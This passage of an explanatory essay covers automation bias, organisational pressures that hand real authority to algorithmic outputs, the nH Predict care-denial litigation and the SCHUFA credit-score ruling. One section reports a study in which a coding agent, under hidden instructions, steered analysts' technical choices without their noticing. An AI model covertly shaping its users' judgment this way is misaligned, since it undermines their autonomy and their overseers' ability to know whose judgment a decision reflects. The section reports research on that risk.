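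Linda Skitka and colleagues found that when contrary information was easy to reach, people's belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether they would follow the computer against it. When the information was harder to get, that belief mattered much less than how attentive people were and how much effort they made. A hospital that shows a contradictory lab result on the same screen as the recommendation may therefore remove most of the effort of checking, but staff who trust the computer more may still follow it.

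Anchoring affects even people who look at the evidence. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that a number people have just seen pulls their later estimates towards it, even when it is irrelevant. The Transmitter describes a study in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, and their sentences shifted with the dice. They are unlikely to have trusted the dice, so overtrust cannot explain the result. At Grand Forks, even the officials who allowed for error started from 49 feet and worked out how much the river's level might differ from it.

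A system that is nearly always right gives people little reason to keep checking it. Suppose an output is correct 99 times in 100 and each check takes ten minutes. A reviewer who checked every output would spend more than 16 hours, on average, for each error found, and most people would stop long before that. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a system can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. Experience doesn't guarantee protection. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

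Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the field in 2010 and found that bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis. A recommendation saves more effort than a forecast, and it hides the step where someone chose a margin or a threshold.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, someone follows a system's prompt, or lack of one, without consulting readily accessible evidence against it. For example, a doctor might prescribe the recommended drug without opening the patient's allergy record. In the strong form, the person knows about the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. The doctor might read about the allergy but still prescribe the drug, assuming the system must have allowed for it.

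The three researchers regard the weak form as close to negligence. The strong form involves deference, which they find troubling even apart from any harm it may cause, because it interferes with people's autonomy and with their duty to use their own judgment when the stakes are high.

Both forms of bias require that contrary evidence was available to the person. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction when nothing available contradicts it has made a mistake but hasn't shown bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude people whose workload makes it unreasonable to expect them to check, and in those cases the fault lies with whoever set the workload.

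Following a system against one's own evidence can also be right. Suppose a technician and a monitoring system each judge whether a valve is open, open and closed are equally likely, and their errors are independent. The technician is right 80 percent of the time and the system 95 percent. The system is right and the technician wrong in 0.95 × 0.20, or 19 percent, of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.80, or 4 percent. When they disagree, the system is therefore right about 83 percent of the time. A technician who always defers will sometimes give up a correct judgment for a wrong one, but will make fewer errors overall than one who never defers.

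One bad outcome cannot show that someone trusted a system more than its record warrants. The calculation also covers only the state of the valve, so a good record at reading valves is not a reason to let the system decide whether a possible leak justifies shutting down the plant.

### Counting overturned judgments

To measure automation bias, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the output. They often ask for a judgment, show the advice and ask again. They then count how often people abandon a correct first judgment for wrong advice, which the medical literature calls accepting a negative consultation.

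Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this method with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. Each time, they worked under time pressure on half the images. The AI improved their performance overall, but about 7 percent of the time they abandoned a correct first judgment in favour of the AI's wrong advice. An earlier review by Goddard and colleagues reported rates of 6 to 11 percent in other medical specialties.

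Some of that 7 percent may be inconsistency, since an expert who judged the same image twice without AI would not always give the same answer. The figure also depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose experts get 800 first judgments right, the AI then gives wrong advice on 80 of them, and the experts switch to the AI's answer on 56. They have abandoned 7 percent of their correct judgments, but they followed 70 percent of the bad advice. If the AI had been wrong on all 800, the same 56 reversals would mean they followed only 7 percent of the bad advice. A low rate of overturned judgments may therefore reflect accurate advice more than vigilant experts.

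For estimates on a scale, researchers can also measure how far the advice moved someone. The weight of advice is

WoA = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A pathologist who starts at 40 percent, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 10/20, or 0.5. Zero means that the person ignored the advice and 1 means complete adoption. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30 percent of the way towards advice on average, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI, where the figure was about 0.54.

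In a related analysis of their own data, the researchers found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's first estimate, and more under time pressure. They treat this as moderate anchoring, but note that moving halfway is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent, because two estimates combined are usually more accurate than either alone. The weight of advice measures how far people moved, but judging whether they should have moved requires knowing the correct answer.

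Time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct judgments more often, but it made their errors larger when they did. Experts with more professional experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more. So when a manager asks staff whether they are sure of a decision, those who say yes may be the ones who relied on the system most.

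Counting only harmful reversals would make any reduction in reliance look like an improvement. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports a similar problem in AI systems that judge the quality of work. A false claim from an earlier screening could change their verdicts, but preventing these changes could also remove helpful corrections.

### A trial with no right answer

These measures need a correct answer, and many of the choices people make on the way to a decision do not have one. Experts usually assume that they keep control of those choices when an AI agent does the rest of the work, as Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) puts it in introducing an experiment published in October. The full account is by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

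The researchers recruited 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. Each analyst used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had raised the farms' productivity, then recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options.

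For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence clearly went the other way. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the share of analysts who sided with the agent on each decision.

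| Decision | The two options | Chose the option the agent favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost, or crop yield per hectare | 92% |
| Weighting | By production, or equally for each farm | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels of productivity, or differences in how productivity changed over time | 82% |
| Farms to assess | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme | 81% |

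Such technical choices can change the decision. Suppose the programme raises productivity by 6 percent on small farms and 1 percent on large ones. Half the farms are large, and they grow three quarters of the crop. The average gain is 3.5 percent if every farm counts equally but 2.25 percent if farms are weighted by production. A cooperative that wants a gain of at least 3 percent would extend the programme based on the first average and end it based on the second. The right weighting depends on whether the cooperative cares more about its typical member or its total harvest, which is for the cooperative to decide.

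On average, the analysts sided with the agent 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. So reversing the coin flip changed the probability that an analyst would choose a given option by 72 percentage points.

Many of the analysts may have had no view of their own when the agent stated its preference. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77 percent of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But analysts who had already chosen a side still switched 60 percent of the time when the agent favoured the other option, compared with 6 percent when it agreed with them, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

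Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When the researchers asked for their reasons, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. This need not be dishonest, since someone explaining why they chose yield per hectare may reasonably give the argument without its source. But a manager can't tell from the explanation whether the judgment was the analyst's own or borrowed.

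The agent had a weaker effect on the analysts' final recommendations. When it favoured extending the programme, 54 percent of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36 percent when it favoured ending it. In their main analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 points, just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid reports that the effect was significant without adjustments for the analysts' characteristics (p = 0.037). The agent also seemed to make analysts more likely to recommend a policy that clashed with their own estimate, but that 23-point effect was not significant.

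By this stage the analysts could compare a calculated result with the cooperative's target of a 3 to 4 percent gain, so they needed the agent's opinion less. But the earlier decisions had shaped that result. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or end the programme using only the coin flips on the analytical decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. An organisation that asks a person to approve only the final recommendation may be applying this safeguard after the choices that largely determine the recommendation.

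The trial has clear limits. The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's leanings to measure their effect, and ordinary use may produce a smaller one. They tested one task, with synthetic data and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had two years of analytical experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Both options were always defensible, so an analyst who accepted a sound argument did nothing wrong, and the 86 percent measures influence rather than error.

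The agent may have helped the analysts in other ways. The 50 who used it took a median of 65 minutes, and three of them made serious methodological errors. Another 11 analysts chose to work without it. They took a median of 90 minutes, and six of them made such errors. The groups are not properly comparable, because the analysts who worked alone had less experience on average.

The trial may also understate the problem in ordinary use because coin flips determined the agent's preferences. Those preferences pushed analysts in different directions, so their influence tended to cancel out across the group. An agent's normal preferences would push everyone the same way. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91 percent of test runs. If ten research teams used that agent and reached the same conclusion, readers could mistake one model's preferences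 for ten independent findings.

### Surrender, and the end of "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberate thought. In three experiments with 1,372 people, they used puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

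Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether its answers were right. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points compared with working alone when the assistant was right, and fell by 15 when it was wrong. People who used the assistant were also more confident, even after errors. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback improved performance but did not remove the pattern.

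On those figures, people would gain on average from any assistant whose chance of being right, p, was above about 38 percent (where 25 × p equals 15 × (1 − p)). "Surrender" is therefore not pure loss, and an assistant that is usually right is worth consulting. But people become more confident whether it is right or wrong, so their confidence no longer helps anyone spot the cases that need a second look.

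Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro found that AI suggestions also make people less willing to admit ignorance. Their research, which TecnoAndroid describes, appeared in July 2026 and covered 3,132 people in five experiments. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say they did not know. They chose that option far less often when they saw AI suggestions, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence nearly doubled. Payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

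Unsurprisingly, wrong suggestions produced wrong answers. The loss of "I don't know" is more worrying for an organisation, because saying it is often how a question gets passed to someone who knows more or has the right to decide. A claims handler who cannot tell whether a policy covers a flooded cellar will normally ask a supervisor. With a plausible answer on the screen, the handler may never feel unsure enough to ask.

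### When people distrust the algorithm

People also reject outputs they should have accepted. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this tendency algorithm aversion. They found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. People seemed to forgive human errors more easily.

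Algorithm aversion, or distrust of a system's output, can be as dangerous as automation bias, or excessive trust in it. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

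Public officials do not seem to give algorithms special authority. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction alongside warning signs from another source. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In all three experiments, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert.

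In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched group stereotypes, whatever its source. The civil servants they tested did not show this pattern. These officials took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, reliance on algorithms depends partly on recent news, and findings may not hold from one year to the next.

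An experiment at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point suggests that training may also matter. In 2025 Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets to look at an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

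The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. The paper gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent in its text but 14 and 23 percent in its summary tables, though the ratio is similar in both. The cadets were also better at distinguishing good advice from doubtful advice. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when told it was still in training. The public switched about equally often in both cases. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group.

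Kahn and colleagues attribute the gap in switching rates to the cadets' military education and exposure to AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to accept help, and the raw switching rates don't adjust for that. ChatGPT was also released in the three years between the surveys, and AI errors were widely discussed. The researchers argue that the comparison still holds because the task does not depend on knowledge of technology.

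In education, Goulas and colleagues found that experts intervened more when they were told that the grader was an AI. If people always treated a machine's verdict as final, one would expect them to intervene less. However, more intervention does not necessarily mean better grading.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. The pathology study compared people's judgments with and without AI advice and found that the advice had considerable influence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm's advice with a human expert's and found no extra influence. Both findings can be right if people give a lot of weight to advice in general. The coin-flip trial did not include a human adviser, so a persuasive colleague who argued for one side might have influenced people just as much. But a widely used model can give the same advice to thousands of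 people, far more than a colleague would advise.

People tend to avoid an algorithm they have just seen fail and to stop checking one they have seen succeed for months. The same person could therefore show aversion in the first week of a new system and automation bias a year later. An hour-long experiment may capture only one of these stages.

People also resist advice more easily when they can check it. The cadets had a guide to the aircraft and, in the easier rounds, could see all the features they needed. The analysts had no such check, because nothing in the data could prove that yield per hectare was the right measure. Their agent also gave fluent arguments for one option and seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. Forming a view first evidently did not protect them well, since most who had one switched when the agent disagreed.

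Labels may matter less in joint analysis with an AI than in an experiment on grading. A reviewer who sees a grade labeled as an AI's is prompted to decide whether to trust AI, but an hour of joint analysis involves dozens of small suggestions, few of which feel like a verdict to accept or reject. People's own accounts are a poor guide to how much those suggestions affected them. According to Obozrevatel, the agent influenced analysts who considered the recommendation mainly their own about as much as those who credited the agent with the leading role.

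## How targets, workload and blame shift authority to the output

A person with none of these biases can still lose control of a decision. For example, a benefits officer knows how often a scoring system errs and is willing to contradict it, but has 60 files to close by the end of the day. The officer studies some and accepts the score on the rest. The rules still give the officer formal authority over all 60, but the people who designed the score now have real authority over most of them.

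The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled this split in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). A boss and a subordinate have to choose among several projects, some of which would be disastrous. The boss investigates and learns which projects are good with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A boss who knows picks the project she likes best. A boss who doesn't know would be reckless to pick at random, so she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, provided their interests are close enough. If neither knows, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore settles the choice with probability

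(1 − E) × e

A scoring system offers an answer in every case, so its output settles any case in which the officer doesn't form an independent view. If the officer forms one in 60 percent of cases, the output settles the other 40 percent. If the officer does so in only 20 percent, the output settles 80 percent.

A heavier workload alone can shift decisions from an officer to the algorithm's output. Suppose the officer works eight hours a day, accepting a score takes four minutes, and studying the file takes another 20. With 30 files a day, the officer can study 18 and must accept the score on the other 12. With 60 files, the officer can study only 12 and must accept the score on 48. The output now settles four times as many cases, although the officer works the same hours and trusts the system no more than before.

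Aghion and Tirole included overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates real authority. They saw this as partly beneficial, because subordinates who expect to get their way have more reason to look for good projects. Organisations cannot count on that benefit from software, because its analysis does not become more thorough when people stop checking it.

### When a better output leads to worse decisions

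People tend to check a reliable system less, so as a system improves, its output can end up settling more cases. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans model the consequences for an organisation that can give a decision to a person or to an AI system. If the organisation wants the person to put effort into learning about the options, it is more likely to leave the decision with them. It may also invest less in making the AI reliable, because a person who can rely on a good AI gains less from making an effort.

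A simplified example shows how this can happen. Say a decision is worth 1 if the reviewer has formed an independent view, and a on average if the reviewer just follows the output. Forming a view with probability E costs the reviewer E²/2 in effort, so each further bit of checking is harder than the last. The reviewer chooses E to maximise

E + (1 − E) × a − E²/2

which gives E = 1 − a. The organisation sees only the quality of the decisions, which is the first two terms.

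| Value of following the output (a) | Chance of an independent view (E) | Share of cases the output settles | Average value of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.91 |

Improving the output from 0.2 to 0.4 makes decisions worse, because the reviewer cuts back on checking by more than the improvement makes up for. At 0.8, decisions are as good as at 0.2 and take the reviewer much less effort. An organisation that looked only at results would rate the systems at 0.2 and 0.8 equally, although the output has replaced reviewers in settling most cases.

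The difference matters if the output gets worse without anyone noticing, perhaps because the people being scored have changed. If the third system's value dropped from 0.8 to 0.2 and reviewers kept checking only a fifth of cases, the average value of their decisions would fall to 0.36.

### The price of disagreeing

Organisations can also discourage people from acting on a view they have formed. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess consider decision makers who treat a recommendation as the default and face a penalty for departing from it. The penalty may be institutional, such as a greater risk of an audit, or psychological, since a bad result can feel worse to someone who chose against advice. In either case, the recommendation changes what people prefer to do as well as what they believe.

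Suppose an insurance clerk has to decide whether to investigate a claim. An investigation costs $300 and missing a fraud costs $1,000, so the clerk should investigate when the chance of fraud exceeds 30 percent. Now suppose that contradicting the system means filling out a form and having an awkward conversation, which the clerk would give $200 to avoid. If the system recommends paying the claim, the clerk will investigate only when the chance of fraud exceeds 50 percent. If it recommends investigating, the clerk will pay the claim only when the chance is below 10 percent. Between 10 and 50 percent, the clerk does whatever the system recommends, even with an accurate estimate of the chance of fraud.

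McLaughlin and Spiess show that such costs make people respond too strongly to recommendations, and that withholding some recommendations can improve decisions.

Many organisations create this extra work by asking staff for a written reason only when they override the output. The motive is sensible, since an override can be careless or prejudiced, but a clerk who agrees with a bad recommendation writes nothing. If clerks had to write a reason either way, agreeing would no longer save them work, and the threshold would return to 30 percent.

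Blame can be just as lopsided. The reviewer alone is blamed for a wrong override, while responsibility for a wrong output is spread among the developers, the managers who bought the system and everyone who used it. Suppose a reviewer expects three times as much blame for a wrong override as for accepting a wrong output. If p is the probability that the output is wrong, the expected blame is p units for accepting it and 3 × (1 − p) units for overriding it. Overriding therefore minimizes expected blame only when p is above 75 percent. A reviewer who is 70 percent sure that the output is wrong will still accept it, which is a rational way to protect their career.

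But going along with a system doesn't always protect people from blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described accidents in which responsibility fell on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over the automated system. She called this a *moral crumple zone* because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators misjudged the situation, cut back the emergency cooling, and received much of the blame.

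Fear of being blamed for failures they had little control over gives staff a reason to check the output more carefully, but other pressures can outweigh it. A supervisor may ask about overrides every week, while the disaster that would expose careless acceptance may never happen. Staff also need time to check, and the people who control their workload may never face the blame.

### Staying within 1 percent

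Targets, workload and scrutiny of deviations all feature in a dispute over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need in a nursing home after they leave hospital. It comes from naviHealth, which manages such care for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional public health insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of those insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020. The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients to produce an expected length of stay and a target discharge date.

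The forecast is based on how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that some people leave nursing homes because they cannot pay. Their early departures shorten the forecasts for later patients.

*Finalist* (Ross and Herman, 2023), a collection of the two reporters' work for the health news site STAT, describes confidential company documents that set targets for naviHealth's care coordinators. In 2022 coordinators had to keep their patients' stays within 3 percent of the predicted number of days, and in 2023 the limit was under 1 percent. The company added up the days for all of a coordinator's patients, so ten patients with a combined forecast of 100 days could stay for 101. The two targets are not strictly comparable, because the 2023 target included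 very short stays, such as those of patients who soon went back to hospital, and the 2022 document did not mention them.

A pooled target leaves a thin margin, even though it looks more lenient than a limit for each patient. Suppose a coordinator handles 400 patients a year with an average forecast of 17 days. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, but the time each patient needs varies around the forecast with a standard deviation of eight days. One percent of the 6,800 predicted days is 68 days, while the total would have a standard deviation of 160 days if patients' needs are independent. A coordinator who let everyone stay exactly as long as they needed would miss the 1 percent target by chance about one year in three, and a 3 percent target about one year in ten. To meet the 1 percent target reliably, the coordinator would have to send some patients home early.

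Former employees told Ross and Herman that managers questioned stays that ran past the predicted date. Managers asked employees who repeatedly tried to extend care whether they needed retraining. One coordinator, who had 27 patients and 40 in one recent week, said it was impossible to process everything correctly. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. When families screamed at her, she told them she was only a messenger and that a physician made the final decision.

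UnitedHealth rejected the claim that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives employees incentives to do so. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1 percent target drew on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson said supervisors would look into why a target was missed but would not apply the target to an individual patient's care.

### Who decides when a patient leaves

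UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing from February, contains the company's fullest account of the process. About 1,500 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, review the care of patients already in a facility. They can approve further coverage. If they cannot establish that more care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians called medical directors. Only these physicians can deny coverage, and the company says they assess each patient individually without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the program to help set review dates, but they can choose other dates.

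On this account, the formal rules favor the patient, since a coordinator can approve more days alone but needs a physician to deny them. But who actually decides depends partly on what happens before the physician sees the file. The forecast influences when someone asks whether the patient should leave. The coordinator must then either approve more days, which count against the target, or refer the case to a physician. STAT's *UnitedHealth faces class action lawsuit over algorithmic care denials in Medicare Advantage* (2023) notes that the physicians review recommendations from staff who are subject to that target.

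The target's effect on denials depends on how independently the physicians review cases. If they study every case afresh, pressure on the coordinators will produce more referrals but few wrong denials. If they usually accept the recommendation, the target can affect the outcome even if no physician looks at the forecast. According to Ross and Herman, a supervisor told staff in 2021 that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager replied that the company did not know of such complaints and trained its physicians to read all the documents.

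The families of two patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023. The *Amended Complaint* (2024), brought by the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs, alleges that the companies used the 1 percent target to limit employees' discretion, and that they disciplined and fired employees who departed from the forecasts. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the whole paragraph containing these allegations. Because that paragraph also makes claims about the target's purpose and about discipline, the denial does not necessarily mean that no target existed.

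In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue. They depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

The two sides then fought over which records were relevant. UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' performance targets could not show that physicians relied on nH Predict, because coordinators cannot deny coverage. In arguing this, the company treated formal authority as proof of who had real authority. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered it to produce performance records for coordinators as well as medical directors, and documents on whether the program's designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 9 March 2026). She refused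 the plaintiffs' requests for the source code and for every employee's disciplinary record. She left open, for later in the case, whether the company uses nH Predict to decide coverage.

Elkins cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures along with the program, so it is unclear how much of the increase the forecasts caused.

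The plaintiffs' best-known figure, a 90 percent error rate, is weaker evidence. It is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reports that in Medicare Advantage as a whole in 2023, patients appealed about 12 percent of denied requests for advance approval and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. Out of 1,000 denials, that is 120 appeals and at least 96 reversals. The error rate across all denials could therefore be anywhere from about 10 percent, if all the other denials were right, to about 98 percent, if they were all wrong.

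As of September 2026, no court had decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. That month Elkins let UnitedHealth add a defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, and asked both sides to propose new deadlines. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, had given the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class-action status and required the case to be ready for trial by December 2027. Humana, another large insurer, faces a separate suit over the same program. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), JoAnne Barrows and Susan Hagood make similar allegations about a 1 percent target and discipline.

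### What a low override rate leaves open

Few organisations set an explicit target for how closely staff should follow an algorithm's output, but many record how often staff override it. Override rates are low in several European public systems.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used a score to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could receive. Staff could change a profile, but research published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Accounts of the system attribute this partly to a belief that the process was objective, but also to a lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors, which are separate from trust in the computer.

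Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer more. A 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept the system's risk level in 95 percent of cases. In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend, and they reportedly changed RisCanvi's risk level in about 3 percent of cases.

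These figures could reflect either careful review or rubber-stamping. If a system's risk levels were right 97 times in 100, careful staff would change about 3 percent of them. To override an output, someone must form an independent view, disagree with the output and act on that disagreement, so the override rate is the product of three probabilities. Very different offices can therefore have the same rate, as these invented examples show.

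| Office | Staff form their own view | They then disagree with the output | They then act on the disagreement | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful staff, accurate output | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Overworked staff | 20% | 25% | 100% | 5% |
| Staff who fear blame | 100% | 25% | 20% | 5% |

The first office has no problem. The second needs more time per case. Staff in the third already notice errors but keep quiet about them, so training them to spot mistakes would achieve little.

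Each system's rules also affect what counts as an override. VioGén let officers raise the automatic risk level but not lower it, so an officer who thought the level was too high could not record that disagreement as an override. Staff who enter the answers behind a score may be able to change the result by changing an answer. The records would then show that they accepted the output, even though they had exercised authority over it.

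Changes in the override rate over time are easy to misread too. Suppose staff disagree with the output in 10 percent of the cases they study, and override it whenever they disagree. If the share of cases they study (E) falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the override rate falls from 6 percent to 2 percent. An agency that doubled its officers' caseload could see this drop and conclude that its software had improved.

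## When the law treats a score as the decision

An office that almost never overrides its software can truthfully say that a person approved every case. Whether that approval counts as a human decision affects people's rights, such as the right to an explanation or a review. Lawmakers worried about this before most offices had computers. A French law of January 1978 barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated processing, as *Explaining automated decision-making* recounts (Rijo, 2026).

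Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

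Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company could seemingly avoid it by paying someone to click "confirm". In 2017, European data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be more than a token review. That guidance is less helpful when one company calculates the score and another company's employee confirms it.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that sells lenders and landlords estimates of how likely people are to pay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions, much as UnitedHealth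 later argued that only its physicians could deny care.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner in Hesse, who took no action. OQ then went to court in Wiesbaden, and the judges there asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), issued on 7 December, held that a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 when it plays a determining role in whether a bank grants a loan. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The judges found the word "decision" broad enough to cover the calculation of a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect was significant because, as the Wiesbaden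 court had found, a bank would refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

The judges also wanted to close a gap. If the law treated only the bank's action as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The bank had formal authority over the loan, but the ruling was based on who had real authority. If a low score almost always leads to a refusal, Article 22 still covers the score even when a bank clerk opens every file. This conclusion depends on a finding of fact about how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank but only as information at another.

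A high refusal rate among low-scoring applicants does not show whether a bank is following the score or judging their finances for itself, just as a low override rate does not show whether staff are rubber-stamping. Comparing applicants just below and just above the bank's cut-off score would help. If the cut-off is 600 and the bank refuses 95 percent of applicants who score 599 but only 20 percent of those who score 601, differences in their finances can hardly explain the gap.

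Under the judgment, a firm that supplies scores may not produce a decisive score unless one of the exceptions applies, and it must explain the logic behind the score to the person concerned. Its legal position now depends partly on how its customers use its scores. A lender that doesn't want the score to count as the decision has to give real weight to other information, and would be wise to keep records that show this. If the lender's own process runs without meaningful human involvement, Article 22 can apply to the lender too.

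### Proving that the score decided

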